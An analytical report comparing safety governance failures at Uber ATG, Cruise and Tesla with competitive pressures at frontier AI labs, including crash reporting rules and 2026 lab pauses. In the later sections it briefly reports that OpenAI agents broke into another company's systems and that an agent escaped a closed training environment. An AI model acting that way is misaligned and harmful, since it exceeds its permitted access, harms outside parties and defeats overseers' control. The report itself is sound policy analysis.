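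Uber's blind spot, pedestrians crossing mid-block, was easier to find because its safety drivers regularly met them. A claim that the cars were safe around pedestrians on the Tempe route would have needed evidence that covered mid-block crossings. Uber could then have changed the software to account for them, or argued that the safety driver would cope. The second argument would have again raised the question of whether anyone was checking on the safety drivers.

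However, a company can have a lot of safety paperwork and still miss the hazard. Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired after the crash, quotes part of a safety report that Cruise published in November 2022. That part sorts malfunctions into five grades, from a fault that can wait until the end of the shift to a total loss of the main driving system, and prescribes a response to each. The scheme was careful, but none of the grades applied when the car ran the woman over, because nothing had broken. The scheme did end the dragging, but only because the car misclassified the uneven turning of its wheels as a fault.

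Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for weaknesses in a system that is working as designed, and Uber's software had one too. A safety process that looks mainly for broken parts will overlook such weaknesses.

Safety cases can also become a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the task as paperwork. A safety case might have caught the flaws at Uber and Cruise, but only if an assessor had tried to prove its argument wrong.

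### Getting the whole crash into the report

Cruise already had an approval step for its crash reports, and the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, approved the first one although she knew about the dragging.

The employee who had set up Cruise's system for reporting to NHTSA was on holiday at the time of the crash. This person later told Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors (GM), that the report should have included the dragging. So somebody at the company understood the requirement, but Cruise's process did not make sure that the draft was read by someone who understood it.

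Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. An engineer who had seen the data would almost certainly have noticed that the draft ended too early. The firm also recommended that Cruise file an amended report whenever Cruise learned a new material fact.

Quinn Emanuel's rule would have made the most difference to the ten-day report. Cruise's paralegal needed approval only for a change, so nobody checked the statement that there were "no updates." The rule would have required an engineer and a lawyer to sign that statement, a full week after the company's leaders had discussed the dragging.

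It is harder to say whether a second reader would have helped with the first report. One would have helped if Fenrick had just read the draft in a hurry, but less so if the reviewers believed, as some staff said they did, that the report did not have to cover what happened after the collision.

One accountable executive might have settled that question. Quinn Emanuel found "no captain of the ship", and Vogt later recalled "getting inconsistent reports as to what was shared" with regulators. Senior leaders never brought the briefing teams together to compare what officials had seen and asked. If they had, they should have realised that only the last group of officials had asked about the dragging. An executive who had to sign a statement that regulators had received every material fact would have had a strong personal reason to hold that meeting. US chief executives have had to certify their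 companies' financial reports in much the same way since 2002.

The firm's other recommendations mostly address the confusion of those first days:

- a small crisis team with one leader, which stays in place until the crisis is over
- staff investigators, possibly former police officers, who gather facts quickly
- regular training in what regulators require, and in treating them as partners
- a regulatory team drawn from the legal, engineering, safety, communications and government affairs departments, reporting to the chief executive with oversight from the board.

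This recommendation would probably have brought out the facts hours earlier, because investigators could have spoken to the remote operators and the contractor at the scene that same night. A crisis team also needs preparation, though. Koopman notes that Cruise had an incident response plan but set it aside within hours after finding it "too manually intensive". The plan probably needed more rehearsal or fewer steps. Cruise also first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it.

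Having the regulatory team report to the chief executive is the least convincing part, because in October 2023 the chief executive had asked for a four-second video that left out the robotaxi. The board's oversight would have mattered more than the reporting line. Cruise corrected its account under pressure from GM, which had authority over Cruise's managers and was further removed from the events of that night.

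### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Most of these practices fit within a safety management system (SMS), and researchers have tried to measure whether organisations with an SMS have fewer accidents. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is weakest for rare disasters, which matter most here.

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), prepared for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found that 37 of 2,009 articles addressed whether these systems are effective. Very few of the 37 concerned transport.

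| What the 37 studies covered | Number |
|---|---|
| Injuries and health at work | 23 |
| Rare accidents with severe consequences | 14 |

| How they measured safety | Number |
|---|---|
| Objective measures, such as accidents or employees' behaviour | 19 |
| What people in the organisation said about safety | 18 |

Several of the 19 studies with objective measures found significantly lower accident rates in organisations with a certified SMS. The studies did not agree on which parts of an SMS made the difference. Studies based on self-reports commonly found that management commitment and safety communication were important.

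Later accounts can overstate the strength of this evidence. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review, evidently Thomas's, as concluding that SMSs improved safety in aviation, shipping and rail. Thomas concluded that SMSs appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but few of the studies he reviewed came from those three.

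Of the five countries in De Bell and colleagues' own review, only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted an SMS approach for its hospitals. From 2008 to 2012, a national programme required every public hospital to set up a certified SMS and follow guidelines on ten priority risks, such as mixing up patients. It aimed to halve adverse events and potentially preventable deaths within five years. Some aspects of safety improved, but implementation and results varied widely between hospitals. The programme introduced the guidelines and the SMS together, so it is hard to tell which helped.

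Workplace injuries are common enough to allow larger studies. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. The working paper, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government injury data. BSI, which sells such certification, reports the main result as a 20 percent fall in injury and illness cases compared with similar workplaces without a certificate.

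Another certifier, Bureau Veritas, reports that the researchers also found that safer organisations were more likely to seek certification. Simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore exaggerate the benefit of certification. Matching similar workplaces reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a company that cares about safety may differ from others in ways that no dataset records.

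Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, followed 211 US-listed manufacturers that gained the certificate and found that their safety then improved by more than expected. It improved most where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one step spreads quickly to the next. A fleet of test cars running on shared software arguably fits that description. But factory injury rates provide little direct evidence about the danger to pedestrians.

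There may never be enough data to show whether safety management systems prevent disasters. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* notes that their benefits are hard to demonstrate because suitable safety statistics are lacking. Uber ATG had one fatal crash in more than three million test miles. If a safety management system had halved the risk of such a crash, nobody could have detected the difference from one company's figures.

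The history of the SMS helps explain why some companies have one only on paper. Thomas says it grew haphazardly. When regulators stopped prescribing detailed rules and made companies responsible for managing their own risks, the companies asked what they had to do to comply. Regulators responded by compiling a list of activities that looked like good practice. A company can do everything on such a list mainly to satisfy the regulator.

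Mark Fleming made a similar point in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that two companies can look the same on paper, but that a system's effectiveness depends on the maturity of the safety culture behind it. This fits Cruise's experience, but it offers little help to a board, which can order a new procedure more easily than it can change a culture. The procedures most likely to keep working in a poor culture are those that give a decision to someone outside that culture.

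### When the leaders already know

Some of the failures happened because the people in charge did not have the facts or had not put them together. Ordinary, inexpensive practices would probably have caught these failures. Weekly video checks would probably have revealed Uber's problem with phones, and a change review would probably have kept a second person in its cars or forced it to slow them down. An engineer asked to approve Cruise's ten-day report would almost certainly have corrected it, and an audit would probably have found Tesla's missing crashes.

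In other cases, the leaders had already received the warning. Seven people at Uber received Miller's email, and Vogt had seen the engineers' chart when he decided to keep Cruise's fleet running. With a better channel for raising concerns, they would only have received the same warnings again. A channel that also reached the board might have helped Miller, but he wrote five days before the crash, and few boards act that fast. A rule that halted testing automatically would have had a better chance of working, if Uber had adopted it before the accidents became routine.

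Tesla's failure to reply to the NTSB belongs with these cases. Board tracking is about the simplest practice in the table. The company lists every recommendation from an outside investigator, with the responsible manager, deadline, decision and reasons, and the board sees any overdue items. In 2019 the NTSB reported that most manufacturers that had received its recommendation on driver engagement had replied with their plans, so replying was evidently not difficult.

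A list of recommendations would have forced Tesla to decide on them and put its reasons in writing, but it could still have decided badly. Directors might have rejected the recommendation to limit where Autopilot worked because they thought customers would dislike the limits. They would then have had to defend that decision after the crash in Delray Beach, which repeated the one in Williston.

The board also has to be independent enough of management to insist that it act. When the NTSB made its recommendations in 2017, Elon Musk was both Tesla's chief executive and its chairman, and he remained chairman until November 2018.

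## What could regulators see, and what could they stop?

When a company's leaders ignore a warning, only an outsider can make them act. Arizona and California both had the power to take self-driving cars off their roads, but each used it only after a pedestrian had died or been seriously injured.

### Three states' rules for test cars

Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to automated cars by executive order in 2015. The order required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before the Tempe crash, added conditions for cars with nobody inside. Their operators had to declare in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state if the system failed, and were registered and insured. The declaration was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the NTSB found that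 the state's transportation department had no process for checking it.

Uber did not have to submit even that, because its cars had a safety driver. The NTSB found that the department's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash.

| State | Application to test with a safety driver | Conditions on the safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, March 2018 | None | Those for ordinary vehicles |
| California | Compulsory permit | Special training, and active monitoring of the car |
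| Pennsylvania, from July 2018 | Voluntary permit | Above 25 mph, a second person in front or enhanced training; a plan to deal with fatigue and inattention |

California's rules might not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber already trained its safety drivers for three weeks and told them to watch the road. As the NTSB describes them, the state's rules did not require a second person in the car or checks of the cabin video.

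Pennsylvania's rules addressed Uber's actual weaknesses more closely. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the rules. The state asked all six applicants for more information before it approved any of them. Companies could legally test without a permit, but all six that tested there had one because it showed that the state approved of their testing.

Even a strict state can stop testing only within its borders. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had no testing permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona.

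Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Elaine Herzberg's death, although it had no permit to revoke. By then the death was national news and Uber had already stopped testing. California had a stronger legal tool, a permit it could suspend immediately, but it took 22 days to halt Cruise's driverless service after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The delay was mostly due to missing information. The DMV had to learn of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended the permit within about a week and a half of getting the full video.

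### NHTSA's voluntary assessments

At the federal level, NHTSA relied on voluntary self-assessments, in which a company describes its approach to safety. The agency suggested in 2016 that it might make them compulsory. Its 2017 policy listed 12 topics to cover, such as how the car detects objects and what it does when something fails, but did not require companies to submit anything. The 2018 version also kept the assessments voluntary. Uber ATG published its first assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

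The NTSB objected that NHTSA gave companies little guidance on meeting the safety goals and did not evaluate the reports they sent. The reports therefore varied greatly in detail. NHTSA wrote only that companies were "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers. Jennifer Homendy, then an NTSB board member who had spent 14 years writing laws, pointed out the big difference between "should" and "shall", according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

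Others had made this criticism before the fatal crash in Tempe. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV 3.0 Comment* (2018) states that in November 2017 the group called for mandatory assessments and a ban on testing on public roads.

A mandatory form alone would not have kept Uber's safety driver off her phone. But if NHTSA had asked how Uber knew its drivers were watching the road, the company would have had to either admit that it rarely checked the video or mislead a federal agency.

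### What became of the NTSB's six recommendations

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations from the Tempe investigation on 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days. The statuses below come from an NTSB letter (2023) and the agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which gives later closing dates.

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
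| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads | Open; "unacceptable response" as of March 2023 |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate them, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Open; "unacceptable response" as of March 2023 |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risk and inattentive operators | No closing date given; awaiting a response as of March 2023 |
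| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | No closing date given; awaiting a response as of March 2023 |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such a process | Closed in December 2020 after acceptable action |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system (SMS) | Closed in April 2024 |

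The two closed recommendations achieved less than the table suggests. One asked an association to pass information and encouragement to the states, which could ignore both. The NTSB closed the other more than three years after Uber had agreed to sell the unit it was addressed to. That closure is no evidence that anyone finished the SMS, and the NTSB now writes that such a system "would have addressed" the risks.

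NHTSA replied within the 90 days and declined both recommendations. NHTSA (2020) wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge such reports, and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to classify this as an acceptable response, but the NTSB refused. NHTSA still lists both recommendations as open.

Arizona's governor promised through a spokesman to review the NTSB's recommendations, AZPM reported in *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. More than three years later, the NTSB was still waiting for an answer. Tesla also left NTSB recommendations unanswered.

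### What the crash-reporting order made visible

NHTSA was stricter about crashes that had already happened. It served the Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021 and at first gave them 24 hours to report a crash, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

The order has produced a lot of information. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) was able to analyse 1,493 separate crashes of cars that had been using an automated driving system (ADS). In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates that companies will file about 9,600 reports and updates a year, and says the reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations.

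The order also made silence riskier. Cruise had to describe its crash in writing, so leaving out the dragging exposed it to prosecution.

But the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage or injury. Even today, Uber would not have to report the sidewalk incident or the near-collision in Robbie Miller's email unless a car had hit something. Nor would Waymo have to report a car that enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order because reporting them would create extra work for companies.

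NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of crash reports. It argued that verification would delay reports that should arrive while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. This approach is reasonable for a robotaxi crash on a city street, which usually has witnesses. It works less well for a privately owned Tesla, because a police officer at the scene may have no way of knowing whether Autopilot was on.

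The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its data can't show which company's cars crash least often. NHTSA considers the order an early-warning system for defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates.

### The 2025 amendment

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The most serious crashes | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Updates | Due at fixed intervals, even with nothing new | Due the following month, only if something material is new |
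| Minor ADS crashes | Report any property damage | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Months without a crash | File a report anyway | No report |

The minor crashes that companies no longer have to report are mainly those in which another vehicle bumps into an automated car. NHTSA says such reports seldom led to further action. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319, a cut of 39 percent (author's arithmetic).

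The new timetable would have given Cruise five days instead of one to file its first report. An engineer could have read the draft in that time, and the company would have had less excuse for an incomplete account. But the old order's compulsory ten-day update, which Cruise wasted, might have helped a more careful company catch its mistake. Under the new rule, a company that left out something it already knew could persuade itself that it had nothing new to add.

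The order still covers that situation. NHTSA tells companies to contact it as soon as possible if they find an error in a report, and it can penalise them for incomplete or untruthful reports.

### How much a company may redact

A company can claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its design limits, and the narrative. For the narrative, it must put brackets around the words it wants to withhold and send NHTSA a letter justifying the request. NHTSA says that requests should be narrow and that it may refuse them.

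Tesla withheld the entire narrative of every crash in its robotaxi service for most of a year. Electrek reports that it was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, and that it later released all 17 narratives. Most of the crashes turned out not to be the driving system's fault, though Electrek found a few concerning, so Tesla had mostly hidden evidence in its own favour. Its eventual release of the narratives, and its rivals' practice of publishing theirs all along, suggest that much of the redacted text was not a vital trade secret.

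Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the rules still allow companies to hide critical details. It cites a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey in which 89 percent of Americans wanted self-driving companies to be required to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The survey shows support for reporting to regulators, which the order already requires for crashes, but not necessarily for publishing every narrative.

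NHTSA sees the full text, so redaction does not stop it from investigating. But NHTSA says that federal law bars it from giving confidential material to anyone else, including state governments. A state regulator that wants the redacted text has to get it from the company, as California's DMV tried to do with Cruise.

### The rules in late 2026

The current version of the Standing General Order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

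In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a national programme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles, which would also have been voluntary. Transport unions opposed it in the Transportation Trades Department's *NHTSA's Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025). That April, the new administration announced its own framework for automated vehicles. Sedgwick (2025) lists its three principles as the safety of cars already on the road, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment.

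In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have made safety assessments compulsory and limited what states could regulate, but the Senate never voted on it. In early 2026 House members drafted a new version built around a safety case.

NHTSA wrote in May 2026 that its framework aims to "supplant an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations". Companies reasonably object to reporting the same crash in several formats. But states have ordered most of the halts so far. If federal law took away that power before NHTSA had a way to approve cars in advance, regulators would have to rely mainly on recalls.

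A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In April 2025, the state's DMV also proposed regulations that would allow heavy automated trucks on public roads and let the DMV restrict a fleet in stages. A regulator that can limit where or how fast a fleet drives may act sooner than one that can only suspend it entirely.

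Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of the responsibility on the company. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must agree to answer for how it drives. The car must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. The act makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Individuals at the company can also face prosecution.

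A law like this would have given Cruise's executives a personal reason to read the crash report before it went out. American prosecutors did pursue Cruise as a company, but they had to prove a false record in a federal investigation. The British law is untested because the government planned to bring the full act into force only in the second half of 2027.

### The case against prior approval

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, wants self-assessments to remain voluntary and says the approach has "already proven to be highly effective". Participation gives that claim little support, since by late 2019 far more companies had permits to test in California than had submitted an assessment.

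NHTSA made the better objection that nobody had agreed on how to measure whether an automated car perceives the road well enough. A regulator that sets a bad test early may push every company towards passing it. For example, the NTSB, citing Koopman and Osyk (2019), notes that a company can improve its figures in California's disengagement reports by letting the software keep driving when it ought to hand over control. But if Waymo's figures are right, each year without automated cars also means injuries that they could have prevented.

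The NTSB conceded that standards for finished cars would be hard to write, but it was asking for a review of how companies test unfinished ones, which is easier. An official can ask who monitors the safety driver without knowing how to measure what the car perceives. Pennsylvania officials conducted such reviews for six companies. The argument that delay leads to more deaths is also weaker for test cars, which depend on a human to prevent crashes and have not yet been shown to save lives.

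Cruise is a harder case for supporters of prior approval. It held every permit it needed from two California agencies, and neither had found that its car might drive off with a person underneath. A reviewer can miss a flaw that the company's own engineers missed. The Office of Senator Markey (2024) criticised NHTSA for responding only after the fact, but even a regulator that approves cars in advance needs to hear about their failures quickly. Cruise's DMV permit mattered most after the crash, when the agency could suspend it.

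## Do frontier AI labs work under the same pressures?

Frontier AI labs have closer rivals than Uber ATG had and far more money at stake than Cruise had. Some of their leaders say competition makes AI more dangerous, and reports since 2025 suggest it has reduced safety testing. As with the car companies, it is harder to show that rushing caused any particular harm.

### Rivals, investors and deadlines

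By late November 2026 the two leading labs were almost level, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that compared them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the current rate | $81 billion | About $70 billion |
| Value | About $1.2 trillion, publicly traded | $1.25 trillion, privately held |
| Commitments to buy computing power | $895 billion | $750 billion |

Each company has promised to spend about 11 times its current annual revenue on computing power (author's arithmetic), so each has to keep growing very fast to pay for it. GM invested far less in Cruise, a little over $10 billion in eight years. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and calls it "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

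Waymo's long lead probably made it easier to wait for another round of tests. Neither of these labs has such a lead, and a delay of a few weeks could change which of them sells the best model. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. OpenAI said that it had been working on the model for months and that the memo was not the reason for the release's timing. That may well be true, but Gemini 3 could still have affected the last weeks of work.

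Like Uber and Tesla, OpenAI set public deadlines. It wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had met this goal by its own metrics. It also aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since softened that target and now expect AI to do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, together with human researchers. Uber's team, by contrast, was still working toward its launch date when its car killed Elaine Herzberg.

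### Shorter tests and late system cards

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess new models from months to days. A person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 told the paper that testing took six months, and that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

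OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. But automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought to test for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests people need time to find those.

Labs usually publish a system card with a new model, a report on its capabilities, risks and safety tests. In 2025 three of them released important models without one:

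- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no card, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. One of its advisers said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before release.

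When a card was missing, people were already using the model while outsiders had no way to check whether the lab had run the tests. The lab may still have run them. Google's explanation is the weakest of the three, because calling a release experimental does not make it safer for the public. Tesla also called its software a "beta", and some customers crashed while using it.

The labs' own rules contain more direct evidence that rivals influence their decisions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if another lab releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Neither Uber nor Cruise stated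 so plainly in any document that a safeguard depended on what a competitor did.

### What staff have said, and what OpenAI changed after 2024

The best-known complaint from a lab employee came from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

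OpenAI has changed its safety oversight since his complaint. In September 2024 its board made a safety committee independent, with the power to delay releases. When the company restructured in 2025, state attorneys general obtained commitments about how it makes safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes safety as the one narrow area where OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept total control.

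OpenAI also spends more computing power on safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates one of its stronger models with tools. However, it accepted many of these burdens only after its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer.

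OpenAI has also kept dissolving safety teams. In October 2024 it closed one that advised on readiness for advanced AI, and in early 2026 it closed another that worked on its mission, calling the second closure a routine reorganisation. A company can spread safety work across many teams without doing less of it, but Uber's critics complained that nobody at ATG had safety as a main job. The important question is whether anyone left in the company can refuse a launch, which is seldom clear from an organisation chart.

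Anthropic has had departures too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. That September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, left, warning that the people building these systems believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years.

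Coxon's warning is more about the technology than about how Anthropic is run. Sharma wrote about pressure inside the company but did not name a decision that the pressure had changed. Robbie Miller's email to Uber's managers was far more useful as evidence because it gave accident rates and listed remedies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, judges Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). That is an outsider's opinion, and no investigator has examined any lab the way the NTSB examined Uber.

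In July 2026, 1,134 current employees of OpenAI and other labs also joined the calls for shared limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). At Uber, by contrast, most of the warnings that later became public stayed inside the company until after the crash.

### When labs have slowed down

Both leading labs held back some of their work in 2026.

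| Announced | Lab | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run indefinitely | The break-in by its agents, and early signs that its Astra model could be very good at hacking |
| November, about a pause in September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's escape from a closed training environment |
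| November | Anthropic | Training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | A precaution; Anthropic says no accident prompted it |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | A trial of a rule it wants for the whole industry |

OpenAI says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In September, Altman accepted that giving more attention to safety had drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to keep up confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

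These pauses show that a lab can delay valuable work even in a close race. But most of OpenAI's pauses followed the pattern at Uber, which stopped testing after somebody died. Astra is a partial exception. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development because its own tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Astra had not hurt anyone outside the company, and OpenAI's framework required the delay.

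The delay lasted at most five weeks, since OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September (author's arithmetic). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many people were using Astra by then that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This shows how much demand was waiting for the model. Five weeks may have been enough to add the missing safeguards, but the dates alone don't show whether it was.

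Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of a lab slowing down without an accident. Cruise and Uber offer nothing similar.

### Does a lab that slows alone only cede ground?

The usual argument against one lab slowing down alone is that its rivals would carry on, so the world would get the same capabilities almost as soon, possibly from a less careful company. The cautious lab would also lose revenue, staff and influence that it could have used to make the industry safer.

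Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a version of this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads others to follow its example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He thinks this works best when the careful company is in the lead. He also opposes stopping AI development entirely, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

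Amodei himself concedes the main difficulty, which is that a leading lab also speeds up its rivals. If he is right, a leading lab that slowed down would also slow its rivals, which would offset some of the ground it lost. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to underestimate it.

Every lab can also make this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each believe that they are the careful one and must therefore stay ahead, but they can't all be right. A manager at Cruise could have reasoned the same way about Waymo.

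Events in 2026 are mild evidence against the idea that any delay is ruinous. OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice between July and September, yet Parekh's comparison in November placed it almost level with Anthropic. But these pauses lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year. Amodei has a longer delay in mind, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

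Much safety work hardly slows a lab. If a company has already tested a model, publishing the results on launch day takes very little extra work. Uber's failure to check the videos of its drivers had nothing to do with Waymo's lead. The fear of falling behind may justify continuing to train models, but it is a poor excuse for neglecting precautions that take little effort.

Other critics doubt the motives of labs that ask for a collective slowdown. Trent argues that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competitors. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) quotes social media users who suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want protection from Google, open models and China. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks why the industry should police itself.

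The labs' lobbying gives some support to the critics' argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed parts of OpenAI's policy proposals in April 2026 but pointed to OpenAI executives' role in a political fund that promotes industry-friendly rules. Mowshowitz writes that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. This lobbying is a reason to have someone other than the labs write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

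### The limits that OpenAI proposed, and Anthropic's answer

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but wanted shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

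Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure a week earlier. It captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, where lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76.

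If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely pieces of text, and the later models' to a choice among about 2.1 (author's arithmetic). A small change in the score can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do, so a limit would have to be very precise.

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of a limit but raised three problems with this measure, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

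His main objection is that the loss misses what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, in which a lab rewards it for good results. He compared four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

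A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a lab could train in a way that makes the loss look worse without weakening the model. He warns that a cap on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that misbehave. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

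The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, so outsiders can't verify them. But OpenAI's Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some gains from reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disagree more about whether a flawed measure is good enough to start with than about the facts.

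Under OpenAI's proposal, each lab would measure itself on its own private code, so the results would be as hard to compare and as easy to game as disengagement figures for test cars were. If an outsider ran a shared test, the labs' results would be comparable, but the gap that reinforcement learning leaves would remain.

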